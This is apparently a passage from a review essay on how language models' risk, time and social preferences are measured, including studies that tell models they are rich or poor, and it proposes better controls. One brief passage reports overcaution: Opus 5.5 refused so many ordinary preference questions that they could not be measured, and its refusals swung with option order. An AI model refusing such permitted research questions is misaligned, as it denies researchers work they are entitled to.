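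Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on four recent models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers asked each question 50 times, then estimated the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treated as equal in value to the gamble. They count about 9.5 as risk neutral, because a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount when the two options are equal switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens.

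They then reworded the prompt in 37 ways without changing its content, for example by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". Another 31 versions added a sentence that should not matter, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. They also varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

Almost none of this affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, whose certainty equivalents changed by at most 0.19 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was less stable. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across repetitions, but it changed by 0.95 tokens when the options were swapped and by 1.46 depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or separately. Opus 5 is described in the paper's text as the most stable of the four, but the paper's scores measure how much the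 answers vary, so a higher score means less stability.

The other three models may give steady answers because they calculate the gamble's expected value. Among full-size OpenAI models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6 as answers became steadier. Older models also came closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the sure amounts at once or reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

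Mikaelson and colleagues examined the written explanations of older and newer models from seven families. The older models more often gave details of the story more weight than the numbers, while the newer ones more often ignored the story. The newer models' advantage doesn't come mainly from better arithmetic, because even when a model chose the option with the lower average payoff, its explanation usually stated an average, and the figure was rarely wrong.

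A model's choices can also be stable when it doesn't always choose the option with the higher average. In scenarios where a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, models that were cautious stayed cautious in every wording. Their answers were less stable when the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue, and the prompt didn't specify whether to maximise it. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the situation suggests a single rule, whether that is "take the higher average" or "never let the bridge close".

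### Different tasks for the same preference

The same study shows how a model can pass the first two tests and fail the third. When the gamble's average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutral to mildly risk averse. It would have accepted about $9.2 million for certain instead of the $10 million gamble, and Claude Sonnet 5 would have accepted about $7.6 million. A client who tested either model only with small sums would not have learned how it treats large ones. Greater caution at higher stakes may still be sensible, and people show it too.

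Some models also changed their choices depending on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a person. Opus 5's figures were 9.1 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 valued it at about 9.5 in both cases.

Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, including one about how many decisions an AI could make without human review. In one version, it accepted a guaranteed 14 unreviewed decisions in every 100 over a gamble averaging 45, and said it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Calling this risk aversion is questionable, because someone who doesn't want more of something has no reason to gamble for it. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't separate the model's attitude to risk from how much it values the prize.

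Opus 5.5, the next model in the series, refused too many questions for its preferences to be measured. Refusals can also depend on framing. The model refused the scenario about human review 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* provides better evidence of agreement between tasks. It ranked six models from most cautious to boldest in drone, emergency-patient and investment tasks, after adjusting for how dangerous each model judged the situation to be. Five of the six kept the same order relative to each other in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

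The paper reports perfect agreement only after excluding Grok 4. Dropping a poorly fitting model after seeing the results makes agreement easier to find, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the drone ranking were random, removing the worst-fitting model would leave the other five in the right order only about 4% of the time. However, a model's caution can change a great deal without affecting its rank, as long as the other models change in the same way.

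A model can also give conflicting valuations when the form of the question changes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single set of dollar values can account for a model's judgements of both individual items and pairs of offers, and finds that it cannot.

### Consistency across budgets

A different test is to look for contradictions within a set of purchases. Suppose a shopper spends her full budget of 100 points each day on meat and tomatoes. On Monday, meat costs 10 points a kilo and tomatoes cost 5, and she buys 8 kilos of meat and 4 of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she buys 4 kilos of meat and 8 of tomatoes.

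On Monday, she could have bought Tuesday's basket for only 80 points and added more of both foods, so her choice implies that she prefers Monday's basket. But on Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost 80 points, so her choice that day implies the opposite. If she always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking of the baskets can explain both purchases.

The rule she broke is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which also covers contradictions that run through a chain of several baskets. The usual score, the critical cost efficiency index, measures how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. Her score is 0.8 because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. A score of 1 normally means no contradictions, although *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that it can miss one when the rejected basket costs exactly the full budget.

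Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at new prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set of 25 rounds 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

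GPT-3.5 had higher consistency scores than the people in all four areas, and neither temperature nor personas of different ages, sexes or education levels changed that. But its scores fell significantly when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although it could choose from the same baskets. They also fell when the model had to pick from 11 baskets instead of naming its own amounts.

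In 2025, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* repeated the risk and sharing tasks with newer models. In the baseline, the models made one decision at a time and could see their earlier ones. One variation put all 25 decisions in a single prompt, and another offered 21 fixed options. Each cell in the table gives the average risk score, followed by the average sharing score.

| Model | Baseline | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
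|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

People average between 0.88 and 0.98 on comparable risk tasks and between 0.86 and 0.97 on sharing. The format hardly affected the two large models' scores, but it could drop the small models' scores from the human range to well below it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had almost no room to improve, so the test probably can't distinguish between today's stronger models.

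Different preferences can also produce the same high score. A shopper who always spends half her points on each good scores 1, and so does one who always spends everything on the cheaper good. A model could follow the first rule in one conversation and the second in the next, and still score 1 in both. In the risk task, putting every point into the account with the better exchange rate maximises the average payoff, so a model can get a perfect score with simple arithmetic.

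The study's persona results illustrate the difference between consistent choices and stable preferences. It tested the models with each of 14 personas and with no persona. Adding a persona made no significant difference to the budget scores in any of 112 comparisons. In the dictator game and three other games, however, it significantly changed the models' choices in 100 of 280 comparisons, and occupations had an effect more often than traits such as age or sex. Switching the games to multiple choice changed the choices in 11 of 20 comparisons.

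These counts include any statistically significant change, however small. For example, putting all the decisions in one prompt changed six of the eight budget scores, but one of those changes was from 0.999 to 1.000.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* recommends that researchers use the default temperature, ask for open-ended answers, present decisions one at a time and avoid personas unless the research requires them. It also recommends reporting how often a model gives an invalid answer. Shared conventions would make studies easier to compare, but they wouldn't make a model's preferences more stable for clients who write their prompts differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such test results as sensitive to the prompt, the model and its version, and the area of choice.

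### Do risk, patience and fairness go together inside a model?

If a model has stable preferences, they may leave traces in its internal activity. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen looked for these traces in several models. They trained a probe using prompts that led to risk-averse and risk-seeking answers, much as Rios-Sialer and colleagues later did for patience. With the probe, they found a single direction in the activations that ordered the models' choices between lotteries.

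Small pushes along this "risk axis" towards risk seeking also lowered the models' discount rates (made their choices more patient), and pushes towards caution raised them. The effect on choices in dictator games was weak and varied by model, so Leng and Nguyen conclude that social preferences are largely separate from risk preferences.

In the steering experiment, greater risk aversion went with less patience. The paper cites the opposite pattern in people, among whom the more risk averse tend to be more patient. The comparison isn't exact, because the human finding compares different people while the experiment changes a single model. One explanation is that the steering direction represents a general preference for the safe option. Money today is safer than a promise of money next month, so a model pushed towards safety would choose it more often. In Goli and Singh's study, GPT-4 discussed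 risk more in its explanations as the delay grew, which fits this account.

Like Cook and colleagues' control vectors, this direction might represent an instruction rather than the model's default attitude. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derives steering directions for Gemma 2 9B from the model's own choices between gambles, to get closer to that default. The changes in discount rate also call for cautious interpretation, because several models' choices about delayed rewards are too inconsistent to imply a single rate.

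### Separating a preference from mistakes

Prediction is the hardest of the four tests, partly because a wrong prediction has two possible causes. The researcher may have measured the wrong preference, or the model may have the measured preference but act on it badly.

Suppose a model can keep some tokens or give them to a partner, and gives in 20% of rounds. It may place no weight on the partner's gain but choose at random in 40% of rounds and give in half of those. Or it may place some weight on the partner's gain, but usually too little to outweigh the tokens it would give up. Rounds with the same payoffs can't distinguish these explanations, but varying the partner's gain can. Random giving stays at 20% whatever the partner would receive, while a model that places weight on the partner's gain gives more often as that gain grows.

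In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to more complicated games. Their method gives each outcome a utility based on four things: the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome. It then allows for several kinds of error. In a single-round game with *n* possible actions, the chance of choosing action *a* is:

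P(a) = (1 − ε) × e^(βq(a)) / S + ε/n

Here q(*a*) is the utility expected from the action, and S is the sum of e^(βq) over all the actions. The precision β measures how reliably the model picks the better action, and ε is the chance of a completely random choice. For longer games, the method also accounts for the possibility that the model discounts later rounds, looks only one round ahead or tends to repeat its last action. The researchers estimate the preferences and the errors together from the same choices.

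Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games, each with a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt. In one game, a contribution gives the partner more than the contributor gives up. In another, the players can prevent a possible loss by contributing enough, and in the third they draw on a shared resource that can run out. The models also completed 15 standalone choice tasks designed to measure the same preferences.

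When given no persona, all three models appeared to value a partner's payoff about as much as their own in the standalone tasks, but they gave it almost no weight in the games. They also appeared to care less about the environment in the games than in the tasks. These differences remained in the last round of the games, when there was nothing left to plan, so poor planning can't fully explain them.

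Preferences estimated in one game can help predict a model's choices in another. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 personas with specified priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They used the preferences and errors estimated in one game to predict choices in the next, without refitting them. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed an ideal player with exactly the persona's priorities.

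This is good evidence that the method captures something beyond a single game. But the model received the same persona instructions in both games, so the success may show that it interprets those instructions similarly each time rather than that it has a stable default. The evidence on defaults is that models gave low weight to the partner's payoff in all three games, and it comes from only three models.

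Even with an assigned persona, the exact preferences varied between games. The persona that cared only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.98 in the game about preventing a loss, but 0.42 in the shared-resource game, where the target was 1. The study used only one wording for each game and persona, so some of the differences between games, and between the games and the standalone tasks, could be framing effects.

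### Disposition, persona or format

There are three main ways to interpret these results. The simplest is that models have real dispositions and the measurements are noisy, as they are with people. This fits the stable ranking of five models across the drone, triage and investment tasks. The risk axis also provides some support, because pushing along it changed choices in more than one kind of task. But noise doesn't explain the preference for the first option, which doesn't average out over many repetitions as ordinary noise should. It also can't explain why all three models in the October study seemed more generous in the standalone tasks than in the games.

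Alternatively, a preference may belong to whichever persona the prompt evokes. This would explain why some of the models that Cook and colleagues tested were far more generous as the dictator than as the dictator's adviser. The effects of occupations and Kimi K3's extra caution when choosing for a person fit this view. The standalone tasks and the games may also evoke different personas.

However, it's hard to see how swapping options A and B would evoke a new character. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (late 2024), Ma varied personas and framing in dictator games and found that a human-like identity did not reliably produce human-like giving. The results varied with the model and the prompt in no clear pattern. The persona view can also explain almost any change afterwards by supposing that the prompt evoked a different persona. To test it properly, a researcher would have to predict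 which persona a prompt evokes and what that persona would choose.

The most sceptical view is that the format of the questions produces the preferences. This is convincing for the small models whose scores fell when 25 decisions shared one prompt, and it accounts for the effect of option order. Rewording a dictator game as a currency trade provides less clear evidence, because the new wording also changed the relationship between the players. But the view does not easily explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's answers hardly changed across dozens of wordings, or how estimates from one game could predict choices in another with different rules.

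GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the first view very well either. It seems to apply a reliable procedure to gambles with stated odds, which may not reflect a taste for risk. Opus 5's choices vary more with wording, but they also depend more on what the decision is about, so they may be harder to measure but reveal more about what it favours.

The best interpretation therefore probably depends on the model and the task. Format explains much of what small models do when the options are close in value, while role matters more in games that involve other people. The case for a lasting disposition is strongest when a model's choices are consistent across tasks that don't share an obvious calculation, but few studies have tested this.

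### A rule for judging the effect of wealth

A prompt that makes a model poor adds both information and words. The measured change in its choices is therefore the sum of two effects:

measured shift = effect of wealth + effect of wording

The difference between a model's answers to one prompt describing scarcity and one describing wealth combines the effect of wealth with the effect of wording. A researcher can estimate the effect of wording separately by changing the prompt in ways that should not matter. If those changes move the measured preference by up to *r*, a shift of *r* or less between the scarcity and wealth prompts could be due to wording alone, so only a larger shift should count as an effect of wealth.

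In the token gamble, adding irrelevant sentences moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by up to 0.91 tokens, even after Mikaelson and colleagues left out the most extreme fifth of the results. A fall of 0.7 tokens after a sentence about poverty would therefore not be evidence of a wealth effect, but a fall of 3 tokens would be much more convincing. The same irrelevant sentences didn't change GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent at all, so a fall of 1 token would be enough for that model. Researchers therefore need to measure the threshold separately for each model and task.

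The harmless changes should also resemble the wealth prompt. "You have $12 left" is a short personal statement placed before the choice, so a fair comparison might be "You have a brown coat" in the same place. Changing only the order of the options would not measure the possible effect of adding a sentence about the chooser.

A researcher can detect smaller effects by averaging over many prompts. For instance, she could write 30 prompts, each with a rich and a poor version that differ only in the amount of money, and average the 30 differences. She should then compare this average with the average of 30 differences caused by harmless rewording, which will usually be much smaller than the largest of them because wording effects in opposite directions partly cancel. A small shift towards caution in nearly all 30 pairs would be better evidence than a large shift in one.

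A shift that passes this test might still come from the model playing a poor person. To check, researchers can give the model a fixed role, such as a financial adviser, and vary only the client's wealth. If the shift remains, the model has responded to the client's circumstances without being told that it is poor itself.

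## Single decisions made by models told they are rich or poor

Two studies from spring 2026 varied how rich or poor a prompt said a model was and recorded the model's decisions. In one, most models offered another player less money when their prompts said they had savings. In the other, a model gambled far longer as a poor person than as a rich one. Whether either result is surprising depends on how wealth should affect a decision.

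### How wealth should change a gamble

A gamble with an even chance of winning $30 or losing $25 is worth $2.50 on average. Economists often assume that a person's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so losing half of what she has lowers her utility by the same amount whether she is rich or poor. If she has $50, the gamble would leave her with $80 or $25. The average of ln 80 and ln 25 is the logarithm of √(80 × 25), so the gamble is as good to her as having $44.72 for certain. That is less than the $50 she already has, so she refuses. If she has $10,000, the same calculation gives √(10,030 × 9,975), or about $10,002.46, so she accepts.

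Her utility function is the same in both cases. She accepts if (W + 30)(W − 25) > W², where W is her wealth, which simplifies to W > 150. Her wealth affects the choice only because the stakes are fixed amounts. If the gamble would instead raise her wealth by 60% or cut it in half, she would refuse at any level of wealth, because 1.6 × 0.5 is less than 1.

A popular idea predicts the opposite, that need makes people gamble. Suppose she has $50 and will lose her flat tonight unless she pays $80 in rent. If she keeps the $50, she will certainly lose the flat, but the gamble gives her an even chance of saving it. Gambling may then be sensible, but only because $80 is worth so much more to her than any smaller sum. A prompt that contains only "you are poor" includes no such sum.

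How someone became poor may also affect how much risk they take. Prospect theory predicts that people take more risk when they see themselves as facing losses, but someone can have a low balance without having recently lost money. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes research by Imas that reconciled conflicting findings on risk-taking after losses. People took more risk after losses that existed only on paper, and less after money had changed hands to settle them. A study that tells models they are rich or poor should state its prediction in advance, because someone could defend either direction after seeing the data.

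### Ultimatum offers with and without 493 rupees

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) adapted an experiment that Andersen and colleagues published in 2011. The original took place in villages in north-east India, where low wages let the researchers offer stakes worth between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of work. Some participants had first earned an average of 493 rupees in another task. These earnings had no significant effect on their offers in the ultimatum game.

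Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the original instructions, adding a sentence near the start that gave their wealth as either 0 or 493 rupees. The models played as ultimatum proposers and as dictators, with stakes of 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 rupees. Each model was queried 150 times for every combination of wealth, role and stake, between February 2025 and January 2026. The instructions stated that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most. This may help explain why the human proposers in India offered only 19% on average, about half the usual figure.

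The table gives the average ultimatum offer with the basic prompt at the four stakes that people also faced. The effects are in percentage points of the stake and come from a regression that covers all five stakes and two versions of the prompt. The second version repeated the prompt's instruction, from its first sentence, to respond "as if you are human".

| Proposer | Average offer | Effect of having 493 rupees | Effect of repeating "as if you are human" |
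|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | −14.9 | +15.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | −14.8 | +30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | −9.1 | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | −4.3 | +0.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 20% | −3.7 | +20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | −1.4 | +7.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | −1.3 | −6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | +1.0 | +3.4 |
| People | 19% | +1.1 (not significant) | – |

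Wealth lowered offers in every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The fall was large in four models and tiny in three (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Sonnet 4.5). The human estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to +3.8. That interval excludes a fall as large as GPT-4's, at least for money that people had earned rather than read about.

The last column gives reason for caution about the third, because repeating an instruction the model had already received changed offers at least as much as wealth did in six of the ten models. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro meet the earlier rule that a wealth effect should exceed the effect of harmless rewording, and a single extra sentence is a lenient test. The repetition also changed the size of the wealth effect, which grew from 7.9 to 21.7 points for Kimi K1.5 and shrank from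 6.3 to 1.1 for Opus.

### A wealth effect at one stake

The sum of 493 rupees is about 25 times the smallest stake but only a quarter of one percent of the largest. If the models responded to wealth as an economist would expect, the effect should be clearest at low stakes. Polachek and colleagues report one average effect for all five stakes, but their appendix has enough detail to check this for two of the models.

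With the basic prompt, Kimi K1.5 offered exactly one rupee in all 300 trials at a stake of 20 rupees and in all 300 at a stake of 200. Its offers at the two highest stakes averaged below 1%. Nearly all of its wealth effect must therefore have come from the 2,000-rupee stake, where the published averages imply that it offered about 38% without wealth and almost nothing with it. An ordinary attitude to money would not produce a large effect at 2,000 rupees and none at 200.

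Sonnet 4.5's offers didn't vary at the three middle stakes, so wealth made no difference there. Most of wealth's small average effect on its offers seems to come from the 200,000-rupee stake, where an extra 493 rupees should matter least. These two models may have been reacting to particular combinations of numbers in the prompt.

### Less generous, or less afraid of rejection?

Even a reliable fall in ultimatum offers from proposers told they are rich could have two explanations. They may give less weight to fairness, which would go against Hanson's expectation that abundance encourages sharing, or they may risk a refusal more readily because the lost money would matter less to them.

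Suppose a proposer with logarithmic utility is dividing 200 rupees. She can offer half, which the responder will certainly accept, or 20%, which he might refuse. If she already has 493 rupees, she does better with the low offer if it has more than about a 66% chance of being accepted. If she has nothing, a refusal leaves her with zero wealth, which has a logarithmic utility of negative infinity, so she should offer half unless the low offer is certain to be accepted.

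The dictator game removes this difference because the recipient can't refuse. Polachek and colleagues collected dictator choices at both wealth levels, but their wealth regressions cover only the ultimatum game. Other researchers could run the missing comparison on their posted data. Sonnet 4.5's dictator gifts were identical in every trial at four of the five stakes, so wealth made no difference there. At 20,000 rupees its average gift was 35%, and the spread is consistent with gifts of 50% at one wealth level and 20% at the other, but the paper doesn't report which gifts came from which level.

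The written reasoning is also inconclusive. In one of the two examples that Polachek and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "the proposer already has 493, maybe they don't care much and offer 10", half the stake. It gave wealth as a reason for offering more, then dismissed that reason because the 493 rupees were separate from the sum being divided. It also named the ultimatum game and described typical human offers.

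### Stakes, and some mislabelled models

Higher stakes made people offer a smaller share, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000 rupees. Each tenfold increase in the stakes lowered the share people offered by about 4.6 percentage points, roughly twice the drop in the most responsive models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offered share fell at every step, from 6% to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 9% of 20 rupees, 39% of 200 and 10% of 200,000.

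Five models gave away more in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, than they offered in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can. GPT-4, for instance, gave 48 to 50% in the first and offered 17 to 32% in the second. Polachek and colleagues attribute this to a failure to understand the threat of rejection. That may be right, but the ultimatum prompt also included several sentences arguing that a money-minded responder would accept any offer, which may have lowered the models' offers.

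The paper describes some models inconsistently. One passage lists Kimi K1.5 among the models that offered more than people, but the summary table and a later passage list it as offering less, and the appendix supports the lower figure. The first passage also includes Opus, although its average of 20% is almost exactly the same as the human average. The text refers to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the identifiers in the appendix are for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The identifiers are probably more reliable, since a researcher's script needs one to reach a model. Either way, even the newest of these models date from 2025 and are behind today's strongest.

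### A rich, a middling and a poor gambler

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) found a much larger difference. GPT-4.1 played three slot machines in each of three roles, without being told the odds. In each round it could bet any amount or stop, and a win paid double the bet. One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%. The third started at 40%, and its odds rose by 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model played 50 separate sessions of up to 50 rounds for each combination of role and machine.

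| Role | Balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

The count of rounds includes the decision to stop, so the rich gambler's average of 1.1 rounds means that it usually refused to bet. The paper's tables imply that it left without betting in 134 of its 150 sessions and placed a single bet of about $100 in each of the other 16. The poor gambler seems to have chosen to stop in only about five sessions. The rest reached the 50-round limit or, presumably, ended when the money ran out. The poor gambler's bets averaged $6.74, or 13.5% of its starting balance.

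Logarithmic utility can't explain this pattern. A bet that pays double breaks even on average at a 50% chance of winning and loses 30 cents per dollar at 35%, so a player with logarithmic utility who knew the odds would refuse both bets, whether rich or poor. If the third machine's odds return to 40% after a win, someone who always bets the same amount wins about 45% of the time and still loses money. A few trial bets would be reasonable while the odds were unknown, but the rich player could afford those more easily.

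Dubedy uses prospect theory to explain the result, and argues that the poor player seeks risk because it is already in the domain of losses, and that it has "an explicit survival goal". But the goal in the table is about improving one's finances, and starting with $50 does not mean the player has lost anything.

### The prompt had already given the answer

The players' goals, listed in the table's third column, are a more obvious explanation. The rich player was told to avoid unnecessary risk, and playing a slot machine is an unnecessary risk. The poor player was told to take calculated risks, and the slot machine was the only risk available. Because the balance and the goal always changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from wealth, and the goals could account for all of it.

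Dubedy acknowledges that the prompts set different goals, but argues that the behaviour went beyond them, because the poor player was not told to stay 34 times as long as the rich one or to describe its strategy as risk-seeking in 85% of rounds. The prompts did set the direction of the effect, though not its size. A model that calls its strategy "risk-seeking" after being told to take risks is mostly repeating the instruction.

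The rest of the data also suggest that the prompt mattered more than what happened at the machine. The poor player's rating of how risky the game was hardly changed between the first round and the fiftieth. GPT-4.1 rated the fair machine 60 out of 100 for fairness and the 35% machine 54, a small difference after so many losing rounds. Dubedy concedes that the data can't show whether the model was completing a stereotype of poor and rich people or applying a learned version of prospect theory.

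Every session assigned a role, so it's unclear whether the poor role encouraged gambling or the rich role prevented it. GPT-4.1 may gamble fairly often even without a role. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), it gambled more than GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both when only gains were possible and when only losses were.

### Changing the goal while wealth stays the same

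*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models went bankrupt more often when asked to set themselves a target, even with the same starting wealth. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, repeatedly chose between a safe exit and three gambles that all lost money on average. They went bankrupt in 18.6 to 18.8% of games without the request to set a target, and in 35.7 to 35.8% with it. An instruction to maximise the reward made no difference by itself.

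The effect ranged from 0.3 to 33 percentage points across the six models. The models also tended to raise their targets during play, so the targets didn't give them a reason to stop. The experiment shows that adding a line about goals can double the rate of ruin, but it can't show how much of the gap between the rich and poor players came from their instructions, because the models chose their own targets, while Dubedy's goals were fixed.

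Lee and colleagues found that the freedom to change bets was another cause. When Llama 3.1 8B chose its bet once and kept it, it went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could choose again each round under the same limit, it went bankrupt in 85%. GPT-4.1 could also change its bet every round in Dubedy's game, so its long sessions may partly reflect this freedom. A single decision with a fixed stake would avoid this problem.

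Descriptions that don't include a goal can have much less effect. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), changing a persona's age and gender did not appear to shift the models' risk or loss aversion. This is another reason to suspect that the goals caused most of the effect in Dubedy's experiment, although wealth is more relevant to a gamble than age is.

### A test that would separate wealth from instructions

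Three balances and four goals, counting no goal as one of them, make twelve possible prompts. Dubedy tested the three that have a number in this table, which gives the average rounds played:

| Balance | No goal | Preserve wealth | Steady growth | Calculated risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | – | 1.1 | – | – |
| $500 | – | – | 7.8 | – |
| $50 | – | – | – | 37.4 |

Filling in the other nine cells would separate the effects of wealth and the goal, because only wealth varies down a column and only the goal varies across a row. The "no goal" column matters most because it is closest to the model's default.

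Testing each wealth level with only one goal, and a different goal for each, can reverse the apparent effect of wealth. As an invented example, suppose a model told it is rich accepts a gamble 20% of the time when its goal is to preserve wealth and 90% when its goal is to take risks. Told it is poor, the same model accepts 10% and 80% of the time. Wealth therefore raises acceptance by 10 percentage points under either goal. But a researcher who compared only the rich model preserving wealth with the poor model taking risks would see 20% against 80% and conclude that poverty causes gambling.

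The gamble should be a single choice with stated odds, such as an even chance of winning some prize or losing $25. The experimenter can then vary the prize to find the smallest one the model will accept. For someone with logarithmic utility and a balance of W dollars, the smallest acceptable prize is 25W/(W − 25), which is $50 at a balance of $50, about $26.30 at $500 and about $25.06 at $10,000. For a model that decides by expected payoff, it would be $25 at every balance. A model that gambled out of need when poor might accept less than $25 at low balances.

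A second set of gambles should scale with the balance, for example by either raising it by 60% or halving it. A model with logarithmic utility would always refuse this gamble. Dubedy recommends scaled bets and intermediate balances for future work. Both would help, but neither would separate wealth from goals.

### Harmless changes to the prompt

Each prompt also needs the kind of harmless rewordings described earlier. In an example from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of her $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The prompt describes the same odds as either a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance that there won't be one.

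The rich and poor versions should also match in tone, because a difference in wording can have an effect large enough to hide a wealth effect of ten percentage points. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models made the pro-social choice 68.8% of the time when the prompt used cooperative language, and 4.3% of the time when it described the same underlying problem in instrumental terms.

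Polachek and colleagues changed only the number, which avoids differences in tone, but the number itself may affect the answer. A control could use the same figures without mentioning money, such as "Your customer number is 50" or "Your customer number is 10,000". If the customer number moved the threshold as much as the balance did, the model would be responding to the digits rather than the money.

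Testing more wordings of a prompt is also more informative than repeating the same wording. When Polachek and colleagues repeated the instruction to respond as a human, Sonnet 4.5 offered 30% in all 1,500 trials, so another thousand would have added nothing. Dubedy's tiny *p*-values have a related limit, because the 450 sessions used three role descriptions and show only how GPT-4.1 responds to those three. Ten wordings of each of the twelve prompts would allow the averaging described earlier.

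### "You have $50" and "Maria has $50"

The last comparison is between prompts that tell the model it is rich or poor and prompts that describe someone else's finances, such as "Maria has $50. Should she accept?" Like the adviser test suggested earlier, this checks whether the model is only acting out a poor character.

A larger effect in the third person wouldn't be strong evidence by itself, because models often follow third-person descriptions more closely. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), assigning utilitarian values moved models' political positions by an average of 5.37 units in third-person prompts and 3.67 in first-person ones. *CLASH* (2025), which had models judge high-stakes dilemmas, also found them easier to steer in the third person in most settings. Researchers should therefore include the customer-number control in both kinds of prompt, so they can compare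 each wealth effect with a baseline from the same kind of prompt.

Results should also be reported separately for each model. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) changed "Imagine you are a person who" to "Consider a person who" in questions about emotions, and the responses changed appreciably in only a few models. An average across models could hide a strong effect in one of them. Writing the twelve prompts in ten wordings and both perspectives gives 240 prompts, which is a small experiment when each answer is one letter.

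### Wealth and waiting

A limited search found no published experiment that changed only a language model's stated wealth and measured its choices about delay or work. For choices about risk, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had GPT-4o and o1-mini imitate people described by several traits, including income, so it doesn't isolate the effect of income. The closest test of choices about delay is Mazyaki and colleagues' disaster role, which combined scarcity with an uncertain future.

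A delay experiment could use the same balances and goals as the gamble and state that both payments are certain. It could test a prediction from *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019), which proposes that people choose the payment that makes their wealth grow fastest. In one version of this theory, a person switches from the earlier payment to the later one as she becomes richer.

Suppose she must choose between $100 in one month and $250 in two, and her wealth W doesn't otherwise change. Her monthly growth rate is ln(1 + 100/W) if she takes the earlier payment and ln(1 + 250/W)/2 if she waits. With $50, these are 1.10 and 0.90, so she takes the earlier payment. With $10,000, they are about 0.0100 and 0.0123, so she waits. Her choice switches when her wealth is $200. Hanson's theory associates scarcity with self-control and saving, which suggests the opposite pattern, so the experiment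 could count against one of the two accounts as a description of the model's choices.

### Wealth and work

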